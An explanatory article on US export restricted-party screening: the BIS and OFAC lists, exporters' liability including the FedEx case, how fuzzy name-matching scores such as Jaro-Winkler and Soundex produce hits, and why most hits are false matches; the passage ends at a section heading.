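# False matches in restricted-party screening by exporters

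## What exporters must screen and why a near match matters

In restricted-party screening, exporters in the United States check their customers against government lists of people and companies that US law restricts them from supplying. Software does most of the searching. Suppose a company in Ohio receives an order for forty pressure sensors from Kestrel Bay Trading LLC, a distributor in Dubai. A clerk types the name into the screening program, which returns an entry for Kestral Bay General Trading, also in Dubai, from a list that the US Commerce Department keeps. One vowel differs, and the listed name has an extra word. The program cannot determine whether these are two spellings of one firm's name or the names of two unrelated firms, so someone at the company has to do so before the sensors can ship.

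A *listed party* is a person, company or address named on a government restricted-party list. A *hit* is an entry that the screening software returns as a possible match for someone to review. It is a *true match* if the party being screened is the listed party, and a *false match* if not. A *miss* is a listed party that the software or the reviewer lets through. False matches accumulate in a queue where staff can see them, but a miss looks like an ordinary sale, and the exporter may first learn of it from an investigator.

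### The main lists

What happens to the sensors depends on which list holds the entry. Four of the lists that matter most to exporters belong to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. The fifth belongs to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that runs financial sanctions. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* and the International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* describe their effects. (A license exception is a standing permission to ship a controlled item without applying for a license.)

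| List | Who is on it | What a true match does to a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (BIS) | Parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy | The exporter needs a license for the items that the entry specifies, even where another buyer in the same country would need none; BIS limits the use of most license exceptions |
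| Denied Persons List (BIS) | People and companies that have lost their export privileges | The exporter may have no dealings with the party that would violate the denial order |
| Unverified List (BIS) | Parties whose bona fides BIS has been unable to verify | License exceptions are off the table, and the exporter must get a statement from the party before shipping items that need no license |
| Military End-User List (BIS) | Foreign parties that BIS has identified as military end users | The exporter needs a license for a specified set of items |
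| Specially Designated Nationals list (OFAC) | People, companies, ships and aircraft under sanctions | US persons generally may not deal with the party and must freeze any of its property they hold; for several categories of entry the export rules require a license too |

So the consequences of a match depend on the list. If the Dubai distributor were on the Unverified List, the Ohio company could still ship an item that needs no license, once it had the buyer's statement and no suspicion remained. A match on the Denied Persons List would almost certainly end the sale. If the match were on the Entity List, the company would have to apply to BIS for a license, and BIS generally reviews such applications under a presumption of denial, as the courier company FedEx noted in its *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Other Relief* (2019).

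A buyer may still be restricted even if a search returns no matches. The Military End-User List is not exhaustive, and BIS expects exporters to determine whether an unlisted buyer meets the definition of a military end user. The Entity List also includes some addresses without names. A rule extending that list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties is suspended until January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

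### The Consolidated Screening List

Exporters can search these lists together in the Consolidated Screening List, which also includes lists from the State and Treasury departments. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, compiles the merged list, which is free to search online, download or connect to a company's own software. It has eleven component lists, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Consolidated Screening List API*, the catalog entry for the data feed. The tools update automatically at 5:00 a.m. Eastern time every day from whatever files the agencies have made available, so if an agency's file is late, its new entries will be late to appear in the merged list.

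The search page has a "fuzzy" mode, which finds near spellings and gives each result a score. This helps most with names transliterated from Arabic, Chinese or Russian script, which may have several equally correct English spellings. The International Trade Administration tells users who find an apparent match to investigate further before proceeding. It also tells them to check the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and the agencies' own lists before acting on an entry in the merged list, because the binding terms are in those sources.

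Published counts of the US Consolidated Screening List differ. OpenSanctions' *US Trade Consolidated Screening List (CSL)*, from a project that republishes sanctions data, showed 20,788 listed targets in November 2024, including 8,402 organizations, 7,251 people, 955 vessels and 374 aircraft. OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions* gave 24,462 entities in June 2026, while another aggregator's entry, *US Consolidated Screening List (trade.gov CSL)*, gave 25,660 in May. The counts may not use the same unit, so they are not good evidence that the list grew. The May entry also gave 31,341 aliases, and this number matters more for false matches. A program that compares each customer with the aliases as well as the main names checks roughly 57,000 names, any of which may resemble an innocent customer's by chance.

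The contents of the lists also change. BIS has lately been adding to the Entity List at the slowest pace since 2008, according to the think tank CSIS in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. Even so, the law firm Miller & Chevalier counted 82 additions in just two sets of revisions in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. BIS also amends existing entries. It listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain US electronics for Iranian weapons, then amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name, according to CSIS. Until BIS adds a company's new name to its entry, even a perfect name search would miss it.

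The European Union and the United Kingdom keep their own lists, and companies that trade from there have to check those too.

### Whom to screen, and when

Suppose the order names not only the Dubai distributor but also a freight company in Sharjah that will receive the crate on its way and a refinery in Kazakhstan that will use the sensors. BIS's restrictions generally apply when a listed party has any of these roles, even if it doesn't end up with the goods. BIS's *Guidance for Non-U.S. Corporate Service Providers* (2024) lists four roles in its discussion of high-risk addresses: purchaser, intermediate consignee (the agent or carrier that takes delivery along the way), ultimate consignee (the party abroad that takes final delivery) and end user. An exporter can therefore have three or four names to screen for one modest order, and any of them could produce a hit.

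The most detailed advice on when to screen is in BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), which addresses banks. BIS recommends that banks screen customers before taking them on and regularly afterward, since the lists change continuously. For cross-border payments likely to involve exports, it also recommends real-time screening against the lists and entries it considers most dangerous. It does not ask banks to screen every payment in real time against every list, because it recognizes how hard that would be.

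An exporter has the goods in hand and usually knows more about them than a bank does, so it has reason to screen at more points: when it opens the account, when an order arrives, shortly before shipment, and across the whole customer file when a list changes. The later checks can catch parties listed after the first check. If the Ohio company cleared its distributor in January and BIS listed it in March, an April shipment could need a license that nobody had applied for. But the same harmless resemblance comes back at every stage unless the company records its first decision in a form the software can use.

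### Liability without intent

Exporters have no general statutory duty to screen names with software. The Commerce Department offers its merged list "as an aid to industry", and BIS describes screening against it as a best practice. The law forbids exporting to a listed party without the license that the listing requires, but companies can largely choose how to avoid doing so.

Exporters can hardly do without screening, because a company can commit a civil violation without meaning to. The Export Controls Act of 2018 makes it unlawful to violate the regulations or to cause, aid or abet a violation. The Act requires willfulness for criminal penalties but mentions no state of mind for civil ones. FedEx gave the statutory maximum in 2019 as $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction for civil penalties, and $1 million for a crime. The government has since adjusted the civil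 figure for inflation.

An exporter that screens in good faith can still commit a violation. Export Law Blog's *BIS, For One, Does Not Welcome Our New Robot Overlords* describes how software used by Pilot, a freight forwarder, failed to flag a customer whose name and address closely matched an Entity List entry. According to BIS's charging papers, Pilot acknowledged that properly configured software would have caught the match. Another forwarder, Mohawk Global Logistics, missed a Chinese university's listing because it screened the common acronym, UESTC, instead of the full name. Export Law Blog's *Entity List Screening Headaches Can Be Costly* reports that Mohawk settled for $155,000, of which BIS suspended $20,000, over exports to two listed institutions.

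The blog complained that the penalty in the Pilot case should have reflected the violation's innocent origin, since nearly every exporter now depends on its software and the people who configure it. That is a fair point about the size of the fine, but it doesn't change whether a violation occurred. An exporter deciding how its program should treat "Kestral" has to plan for both the violation and the fine.

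### What counts as knowledge

Some provisions do depend on what the exporter knew. General Prohibition Five, for example, bars "knowingly" exporting to prohibited end users. But the regulations define knowledge broadly, so ignorance is a weaker defense than it sounds. Knowledge includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The government may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts.

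BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, sets out a procedure for applying the definition. The exporter first looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper end use, end user or destination. If there are none, it may generally rely on what the customer says and need not verify it unless a specific rule requires a check. If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. The sale can proceed if an innocent explanation holds up. If concern remains, the exporter should refrain from the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. An exporter that goes ahead with an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge all along.

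Exporters can recognize many of the published examples without checking a list. A small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. A buyer offers cash for a very expensive machine that people normally finance, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Other examples suggest that a listed party may be buying under a new identity. For instance, a new customer shares senior managers with an Entity List company, or asks for a part that the supplier designed for a customer now on the list.

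Under the guidance, companies also should not "self-blind". For example, an exporter may not tell its salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the real end use. Such a policy does not protect the exporter from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. The law can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so the company cannot rely on other staff being unaware of what that employee saw.

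In its 2024 guidance to banks, BIS listed red flags that demonstrate a high probability of evasion, and one of them is a party whose name is a match "or similar to" one on a restricted-party list. The guidance concerned banks' reviews of past transactions, but the same definition of knowledge applies to exporters, and under the guidance, neither group may ignore such signs. The Kestral hit therefore has legal weight for the Ohio company even before anyone knows whether the match is true. If the company shipped without looking into it, there would be a record that it had received a warning and disregarded it. FedEx found that setting the software never to return such hits is hardly safer.

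### *FedEx v. Department of Commerce*

In 2017 BIS charged FedEx with 53 violations for helping to export civil aircraft parts and equipment to Aerotechnic France and the Pakistan Institute for Nuclear Science and Technology, both of which had been on the Entity List for years. The goods were worth about $58,000. BIS alleged that FedEx knew or should have known that its screening software was flawed because it flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched the full name on the list, even where the address was identical or nearly so. FedEx had already paid $370,000 to settle six other alleged violations. It settled the new charges for $500,000 and agreed to outside audits, and in June 2019 it sued.

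FedEx argued that it receives about 15 million packages a day, serves more than 220 countries and territories, and could not police them all. Its objection was mostly about the packages' contents, since it already screened the names and addresses of senders and recipients. It called working out whether a sealed package held a controlled item "a virtually impossible task." For a foreign-made computer, for example, the answer may depend on the share of US components inside. FedEx said that because it could not tell, the only safe course was to refuse every shipment to a listed party, including lawful ones such as a camera with too little American content to fall under the rules.

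In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found it rational to hold carriers to a stricter standard than their customers, because carriers are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to handle the regulations. The judge also found that the rule was not unconstitutional just because some lawful shipments might suffer. On this view, a carrier's high volume is a reason to hold it to the stricter standard, since a business that handles millions of parcels can afford to build a good screening system.

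FedEx appealed only its other claim, that BIS had exceeded its powers by punishing carriers who did not know of a violation. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim in 2022. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, gave three main reasons. Congress had used "willfully", "with knowledge" and "with intent" in neighboring provisions but not in this one. The same court had already accepted liability without fault for "causing" a violation, in a 1993 case about Iran Air. And courts defer heavily to the executive on national security. FedEx replied that "aiding and abetting" has always implied a guilty mind, but Millett found the common law too divided to support that.

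The decision is narrow. The 2018 Act bars the usual route for challenging an agency's reading of a statute, so FedEx had to show an extreme and obvious overreach, a test the court compared to a Hail Mary pass. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether BIS had the best reading. Although exporters can be liable without intent, Millett noted that BIS weighs culpability when it sets the penalty, and an isolated mistake made in good faith may end with a warning letter or no action.

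Two years later the same court reached the opposite result in a case about food imports. The Department of Agriculture had fined Amazon $1 million because foreign sellers sent prohibited plant and animal products to its warehouses. In *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2024) set the fine aside, relying on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that aiding and abetting generally requires conscious and culpable participation. He distinguished the FedEx case by its demanding standard of review, its earlier date and its close connection with national security. His reasoning gives carriers a better argument than FedEx had in 2022, but they would still face the same demanding standard because the 2018 Act continues to bar ordinary review.

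## How matching software turns names into hits

Software that looks only for exact matches, as BIS alleged FedEx's did, misses variant spellings. Most screening programs therefore measure how similar two names are. They give each pair a *match score*, usually from 0 to 100, and return a hit if the score reaches a *threshold* the exporter has set. Most false matches arise because the score reflects only spelling.

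In an invented example, a maker of test equipment in Oregon receives an order from a new customer, Tolvar Microelectronics Co., Ltd., of Shenzhen. One of the lists has an entry for "TOLVER MICROELECTRONICS", also in China. The two companies are unrelated.

### Cleaning the text and narrowing the search

The software first removes differences that carry no information. The Colorado Secretary of State's *What does your standard search logic do?* lists typical steps for a state's register of business names. The search converts names to capitals, changes "&" to "and", replaces punctuation with spaces and drops "a", "an" or "the" from either end. It also ignores closing "noise words" such as "Corp" and "Inc". After similar cleaning, the name on the Oregon order becomes TOLVAR MICROELECTRONICS.

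Scoring every possible pair would take a great deal of computing. An exporter with 10,000 customers and a merged list of about 57,000 names, counting aliases, would have about 570 million pairs to score. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes the usual shortcut, in which a search index finds a broad set of candidates and a slower method scores only those. An index of whole words would find the Tolver entry through "Microelectronics", and an index of letter pairs would also find it through TO, OL and LV. An entry that the index misses is never scored, so lowering the threshold won't recover it.

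### Counting edits

The simplest score comes from *Levenshtein distance*, named after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. A program finds it by building up from the beginnings of the two names. Let d(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i characters of one name into the first j characters of the other. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and otherwise d(i, j) is the smallest of these three numbers:

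- d(i − 1, j) + 1, for a deletion
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, for an insertion
- d(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two latest characters differ

For TOLVAR and TOLVER the cost stays at zero through TOLV, rises to one when A meets E and doesn't rise again at R. Yancey (2005), in *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage*, a US Census Bureau study, converts the distance e into a similarity by dividing by the length n of the longer string:

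similarity = 1 − e/n

This gives 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If both names also include "Microelectronics", they have 23 characters each, counting the space, and still differ by one. The similarity rises to 22/23, or 0.96. The added word doesn't help identify the company, since any chip company might use it, but it makes the one differing character a smaller share of the name. With a threshold of 85%, the software would return the long pair as a hit but not the short one.

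*Damerau-Levenshtein distance* also counts a swap of two neighboring letters as a single edit. Stuart Ridgway of the International Trade Administration illustrated it with the word "star", which is one edit from "stir", "stars", "tar" and "tsar". Under plain Levenshtein distance, "tsar" is two edits away. If a clerk types TOVLER for TOLVER, the similarity is 0.67 under plain Levenshtein and 0.83 under Damerau-Levenshtein.

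### Jaro-Winkler

Another common measure, Jaro-Winkler, grew out of work on matching census records. Winkler's *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* reports that, in test data from parts of Missouri and Washington state, first names agreed exactly in only about 76 percent of pairs of records that described the same person, and last names in about 86 percent.

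The method counts the characters that two names have in common, allowing for some displacement. If the names have m and n characters, c of them in common, and t is half the number of common characters that are out of order, the basic Jaro score is:

J = (c/m + c/n + (c − t)/c) / 3

A character counts as common only if it appears in the other name at a position that differs by at most half the longer name's length, rounded down, minus one. Winkler added a bonus for names that begin alike. If the first p characters agree, with p capped at four, the score rises from J to J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J).

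TOLVAR and TOLVER have five characters in common, in the same order, so J is (5/6 + 5/6 + 1)/3, or 0.89. Only the first four letters can earn a bonus, and all four match, which raises the score to 0.93. If the differing letter came first, as in DOLVER and TOLVER, there would be no bonus and the score would stay at 0.89.

The full company names share 22 of 23 characters, all in the same order, so they should score 0.98, but standard code gives 0.94. In names this long, the code can pair characters up to ten places apart. Working from left to right, it pairs the first E in the customer's "MICROELECTRONICS" with the spare E in "TOLVER". That puts ten characters out of order, so t is 5 and J drops to about 0.90 before the bonus. By this measure, the shared word raises the score by only about 0.01, partly because of this accidental pairing.

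### Sounds, letter pairs and word order

Phonetic methods compare how names sound. *Soundex* reduces a name to its first letter and three digits. Oracle's *Restricted Party Screening*, the documentation for a commercial screening engine, gives the code: B, F, P and V become 1; C, G, J, K, Q, S, X and Z, 2; D and T, 3; L, 4; M and N, 5; and R, 6. Vowels after the first letter are dropped, neighboring letters with the same digit count once, and zeros fill any empty places. TOLVAR and TOLVER both become T416, but so do Tolbert, Telfair and Tolliver, which few people would confuse in writing. *Metaphone* uses more detailed rules for English pronunciation, such as changing PH to F, and its codes vary in length.

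Other programs compare overlapping pairs of letters. TOLVAR contains TO, OL, LV, VA and AR, and it shares the first three with TOLVER. Oracle's default method, a variant of the Dice coefficient, doubles the number of shared pairs and divides by the number of shared pairs plus the number in the longer word. This gives 6/(3 + 5), or 0.75. The method then averages the words' scores, weighting each word by its length, so the perfect match on "Microelectronics" raises the full name's score to 0.93.

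Methods that compare whole names character by character, such as edit distance, can give low scores to names that differ only in word order. "Microelectronics Tolver" and "Tolver Microelectronics", for example, have low edit similarity. Oracle's default method avoids this problem by comparing each word of one name with each word of the other. A *token sort* puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing the names, so the two Tolver names score 100. A *token set* method also tolerates extra words. It makes one string from the words that the names share, and two more by adding each name's leftover words to that string. It then compares the three strings and keeps the best score. "Tolver" therefore scores 100 against "Tolver Microelectronics", which helps if a clerk has shortened the name.

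The same tolerance can produce absurd hits. Suppose a list includes a fictional "Harlin Institute of Technology". The software compares the shared phrase "institute of technology", which has 23 characters, with the full listed name, which has 30. A common formula doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two strings, which gives 46/53, or 87 on a scale of 100. Any other school with "Institute of Technology" in its name would score at least 87 against this entry, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

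### From a score to a hit

The table gives the scores for the Oregon order under five methods.

| Method | "Tolvar" and "Tolver" | With "Microelectronics" added to both |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 83 | 96 |
| Jaro-Winkler | 93 | 94 |
| Soundex, word by word | 100 | 100 |
| Letter pairs (Oracle's default) | 75 | 93 |
| Token set | 83 | 96 |

At a threshold of 85, all five methods would return the full names as a hit, but only Jaro-Winkler and Soundex would return the short ones. A threshold therefore means little without knowing the method, and an exporter that changes its software cannot simply keep its old threshold. Most customers of one trade-screening product choose 80, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*.

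The software then ranks the pairs that reach the threshold and returns them for review, often up to a maximum. OpenSanctions returns five results per search by default, while Oracle's default limit is 500. If the limit is low and the name is very common, the relevant entry could rank too low to be returned.

### Why innocent names score high

False matches are more likely when many people share the same name. Yancey compared random pairs of surnames from the 2000 census using a full version of Jaro-Winkler. In most of the samples, about 4 pairs in 10,000 scored above 0.889. In samples of mostly Hispanic surnames, about 60 in 10,000 did, because unrelated people more often had exactly the same surname. If names on the US lists behaved like these surnames, a customer compared with 57,000 of them would draw about 23 chance matches at the lower rate and about 340 at the higher one. Real screening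 uses longer names and would produce fewer chance matches, but the fifteenfold difference shows that some customers can draw far more false matches than others.

Shared given names can also cause false matches. Oracle offers a "substring" method that checks only whether one name contains the other, so "JORGE" gets a perfect score against "JORGE SALINA AGUILAR". Another Oracle method gives "MOHAMED ABU ABDA" and "MOHAMED MUMU" a score of 0.67, although they share only the first name.

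One remedy is to give common words less weight. ComplyAdvantage, another screening vendor, describes its match score in *How the Search Algorithm Works* as the predicted probability that an analyst would escalate the match. A shared rare name raises this score more than a shared common one. A program that weighted the words in company names this way would give "Tolver" a lot of weight and "Microelectronics" almost none.

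Short names are also hard to match by edit distance, because one changed letter leaves a sixteen-letter word 94 percent similar but a three-letter word only 67 percent similar. A threshold strict enough for long names will miss a typing error in "Lin", and one loose enough to catch it will also return Lim and Liu. Some programs therefore do not apply edit distance to short words. ComplyAdvantage's *What is Fuzziness?* gives a minimum word length of seven letters at the 40 percent setting and five at the 50 percent setting. At 40 percent, edit distance would not match the six-letter Tolvar with Tolver, though the vendor's separate phonetic matching might.

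Acronyms are short names that cause problems whether or not a list includes them. If the list entry for Tolver Microelectronics Company includes its trading name, TMC, as an alias, every other business called TMC will match it exactly. Leaving the alias out causes misses, because an acronym can look very different from the full name. "UESTC", the acronym that Mohawk screened, has an edit similarity of only 0.09 to "University of Electronic Science and Technology of China".

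Corporate suffixes can raise or lower a similarity score. If the software fails to remove "Co., Ltd." from the Oregon customer's name, the seven extra characters lower its similarity to the listed name from 0.96 to 0.73. If both names keep the suffix, the score rises slightly for no good reason. Removing suffixes solves much of this problem, but the software has to recognize them first, and OpenSanctions warns that its company matching is particularly vulnerable to misspellings such as "Lymited".

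Even a perfect name score may not be enough to establish that two records refer to the same party if they contain little else. OpenSanctions recommends supplying birth dates and nationalities for people, and registration numbers, tax numbers and countries for companies. Its main algorithm lowers a match's score when these details conflict, but it cannot find a conflict when a field is blank. An exporter often has only a company's name and address, and the list entry may lack even a full address.

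Whether a customer is flagged also depends on how the software combines the name and address scores. Thomson Reuters' program can average the two or take the higher. If the Tolvar name scores 96 and the address scores 40, the average is 68, below the usual threshold of 80, but taking the higher score produces a hit. Averaging would spare the innocent customer a review, but it would also miss a listed company that had moved across town.

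### One name, several spellings

The Chinese surname 张 is spelled Zhang in mainland China's standard system, often Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong. Zhang and Cheung are three single-letter edits apart, which gives a similarity score of 0.50. A Russian named Юрий may appear as Yuri, Yury or Iurii. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so the same name can become Muhammad, Mohamed or Mohammed, depending on the country and the clerk who transcribes it.

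Different names can also become identical in English. The surnames 李, 黎 and 厉 are all written Li when tone marks are left out. An exact match on "Li" may therefore link people whose names are easy to tell apart in Chinese.

Phonetic codes help only with some of these variations. Soundex keeps the first letter, so Zhang (Z520) and Chang (C520) get different codes, as do Qasim and Kasim. Metaphone gives Qasim and Kasim the same code because it changes Q to K. Both methods are based on English pronunciation.

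*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) measured the resulting misses, which reviewers cannot correct because they never see them. The study took names from the British and European Union sanctions lists and wrote them as a Turkish bank might receive them, with 200 invented customers for each kind of variation. A token-set program with a threshold of 85 found every customer whose name had changed word order or lost a part, and 198 of the 200 with typing errors. It found 181 of those with Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names but only 138 of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Adding a method that compares numerical representations of names, including those in the original script, raised the last two figures to 192 and 148. Rules generated the spellings, so the rates for real customers will differ, but the gap between typing errors and transliteration is too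 wide to dismiss.

Automatic conversion between scripts doesn't reliably produce the spelling people use. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), Gopal and colleagues tested five schemes for converting names from Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, into Latin letters. The schemes matched the spelling in actual use for only 0.8 to 4.5 percent of names. The edit distance between the converted and actual spellings averaged about a third of the name's length.

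An exporter could lower the threshold to catch more of these variants, but it would also get more false matches. One of Huyut's examples is Abd al-Rahman, which becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish. With the hyphen replaced by a space, the two spellings are four edits apart over 13 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.69. The names Martin Holden and Marvin Bolton are also four edits apart over 13 characters, so any threshold on this score that matches the first pair will also match the second.

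### The government's two search tools

US exporters can use two free government search tools, which score names differently. One, the search page for the Consolidated Screening List, gained a fuzzy mode in July 2015. The Department of Commerce's *Update to Important Commerce Data Tool Helps Businesses Improve their Export Services* (2015) identified Damerau-Levenshtein distance as the basis of the score but did not give the formula for converting the distance into a score. If the tool divides the distance by the length of the longer name, the Tolvar customer would score 96.

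According to the help text on the International Trade Administration's *CSL Search* (2025), the fuzzy mode ignores common words such as "company", "corp", "inc", "llc" and "university", so "Water Corporation" returns the same results as "Water". This prevents a shared suffix from inflating the score, but it would also reduce a search for an invented Tolver University to "Tolver" alone. The ignored words are mainly legal forms and very general terms, so an industry word like "Microelectronics" would probably stay in the search.

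A fuzzy search of the list can return names quite different from the one entered. The Ruby Toolbox, a catalog of programming tools, shows a search for "smith" that returned two people named Pridmore-Smith and a company whose name begins with "MID-SOUTH". Replacing two letters turns "Smith" into "South", so a search that counts letter changes could match them.

Users who filter the page's search by country to get fewer results will miss any matches on two of the component lists, Nonproliferation Sanctions and ITAR Debarred. Those lists do not record a country for each party, so the filter leaves them out entirely.

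According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the tool scores a name in two ways and returns the higher score. The first applies Jaro-Winkler to the whole name. The second splits the name into parts, compares each with parts of listed names using Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and combines the results into a composite score. OFAC does not explain how it forms the composite, but Salv, a compliance-software company with a similar method, averages the parts. In Salv's worked example, "rafiq" and "rafik" score 0.92, and "shehadeh" matches itself at 1.0. For the Oregon order, the whole names score 94 by Jaro-Winkler, while averaging 93 for "Tolvar" and 100 for "Microelectronics" gives about 97. This average gives the generic word as much weight as the distinctive one.

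Those figures are only approximate, because OFAC has since changed the tool. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) reports that an upgrade in January 2021 added a third algorithm, and recommends that users who tested the old version repeat their tests. In June 2026 OpenSanctions released an imitation of the tool, reverse-engineered from OFAC's explanations and adjusted against the live version. OpenSanctions' earlier imitations, built from Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, only loosely approximated OFAC's results.

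| | Consolidated Screening List search | OFAC's Sanctions List Search |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Commerce, State and Treasury lists | OFAC's own lists |
| Basis of the score | Damerau-Levenshtein distance, as described in 2015 | Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, with a further algorithm since 2021 |
| User's control | Fuzzy mode on or off | A minimum score from a slider |
| Automated screening | Offers a data feed with fuzzy search | For individual users only; OFAC supplies list files for other software |

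The difference in coverage matters most to exporters, because someone who used only OFAC's tool would miss any entry that appears solely on the Entity List, however well the spelling matched. Only the name field uses fuzzy matching, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). OFAC advises searching for identification numbers both with and without punctuation, because the tool looks for them exactly as typed.

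### Inside a commercial engine

Larger exporters usually build screening into the software that handles their orders. In one such program, Global Trade Management, the exporter first chooses the lists to screen against, one of seven matching methods, a threshold and weight for each field, and an overall threshold, according to Oracle's documentation. The fields can include company name, address, city and country.

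The program scores one field at a time on a scale from 0 to 1. For a company name, it also scores the customer's alternate name and keeps the higher score. If any field falls below its own threshold, the program drops that list entry. Otherwise, it multiplies each field's score by its weight, adds the results and compares the sum with the overall threshold.

Blank fields complicate the sum. Suppose the Oregon exporter gives the name 60 percent of the weight and city and country 20 percent each, and lets blank fields pass. The Tolver entry lists no city. The name scores 0.93 and the country 1.0, for a total of 0.76. An optional setting spreads the missing city's weight over the other fields by dividing the total by 0.8, which raises it to 0.95. With an overall threshold of 0.85, the entry is a hit only if that setting is on. Under the formula in Oracle's documentation, the division can only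 raise a score, although Oracle presents the setting as a way to reduce false positives. That description makes sense if a blank field would otherwise have received full credit.

The direction of the comparison can matter as much. Oracle's example compares "ZIDAN EMAD ABDELHADIE" with "ZIDA ABDELHADI" at a threshold of 0.85. The matching letters score 0.71 as a share of the longer name, because "EMAD" has no counterpart, and 0.91 as a share of the shorter name. An exporter that allows only the first direction would miss the match, so the program offers a setting that tries both and keeps the higher score. The program also treats an accented letter as different from the plain one, so "Göteborg" in an exporter's records may not match a list entry that leaves out the accent.

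When the lists change, the program compares existing customers only with the new or amended entries. If the exporter changes a threshold or another setting, it must rescreen every customer against the full lists. A customer with no matches gets the status "passed". The Oregon customer would get "requires review", and so would its order, even if every other party to the sale had passed. If a reviewer then marked the customer as failed, the program would stop the shipment.

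## How many hits are false

The Oregon company has one false match to clear, but an exporter with thousands of customers may have hundreds. The usual measure, the "false-positive rate", has several incompatible meanings. Some people use it for the share of screened parties that are flagged, others for the share of flags that are wrong. In the same company in the same week, the first could be 2 percent and the second 99 percent.

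### Hit rate and false share

The *hit rate* is the number of parties with at least one hit per 1,000 parties screened. The *false share* is the share of hits that are false matches. Neither measures how many listed parties the system misses, which depends on its *recall*, the share of screened listed parties that it catches.

Companies that sell screening products or advice define the false positive rate differently. *False Positives*, from the financial-data company LSEG, divides false positives by all legitimate transactions, which gives the share of innocent business that the system flags. The software vendor Napier AI puts the rate at up to 5 to 8 percent for older systems. Its *Legacy screening systems VS modern screening systems* treats this as a hit rate, with 50,000 to 80,000 of every million parties needing manual review. The consultancy Davies gives 90 to 95 percent, but in its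 *Secondary Sanctions Screening Whitepaper* (2026) this is the share of alerts that are false, so the same system could have a rate of 5 percent by Napier AI's measure and 95 percent by Davies'.

Confusing the share of hits that are false with the share of screened people who are falsely flagged can produce greatly inflated estimates. Ethico's *Sanction Screening False Positives*, a vendor's blog post, claims that nine out of ten hits are false and concludes that a company screening 500 new hires a year will carry out 450 unnecessary investigations. That would be true only if the software flagged every new hire. If it flagged 2 percent of them, there would be ten hits, about nine of them false.

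The number of false matches also depends on whether a company counts parties or hits. Napier AI estimates 5 to 8 hits for each party flagged, so 50 flagged parties per 1,000 could mean 250 to 400 hits to close. Repeated screening widens the gap, because if a customer draws the same false match on ten orders, one company may count it ten times and another only once.

### Why nearly all hits are false

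Suppose an exporter screens 50,000 parties, 5 of which are on a list. Its software catches 95 percent of the listed parties and flags 2 percent of the others. On average, it would produce 0.95 × 5, or 4.75, true matches and 0.02 × 49,995, or about 1,000, false ones. The hit rate is about 20 per 1,000 parties screened, and the false share is about 99.5 percent. Reviewers would go through about 210 false matches for every true one.

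In general, let p be the share of parties that are on a list, r the recall, and f the share of unlisted parties that the software flags. Then

false share = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp)

In the example, p is 1 in 10,000, so the group that can produce false matches is about 10,000 times the size of the group that can produce true ones. Even a small error rate in the large group therefore produces far more hits than the small group can. The table keeps recall at 95 percent and varies the other two numbers.

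| Listed parties among 50,000 | Share of unlisted parties flagged | Hit rate per 1,000 | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 20 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2 | 95.5% |
| 500 | 2% | 29 | 67.6% |
| 0 | 2% | 20 | 100% |

Cutting the false matches from 1,000 to 100 would save the exporter a lot of work, but the false share would still be above 95 percent. To bring it down to half without losing recall, the software would have to flag no more than about one unlisted party in 10,500. With 500 listed parties in the file, the same software would produce a false share almost a third lower. If none of an exporter's customers are listed, all of its matches will be false, whichever software it buys.

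The false share is also a poor guide to how many listed parties a program misses. If recall fell from 95 to 40 percent, the exporter would catch two listed parties instead of five, but the false share would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. A program that caught one of the five and flagged 20 innocent parties would miss four listed parties, yet its false share would be 95 percent, lower than the original 99.5 percent.

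So a high share of false matches does not by itself show that software is bad, because well-designed software may produce the same share. But reading a few of the false matches can show that the matching is crude. ACAMS Today (2019), a magazine for financial-crime specialists, describes bank software that flagged senders in Alabama as possible matches for the terrorist group al-Shabab, and payments to a pizzeria on Cuba Avenue in Staten Island as possible dealings with Cuba.

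### What exporters have reported

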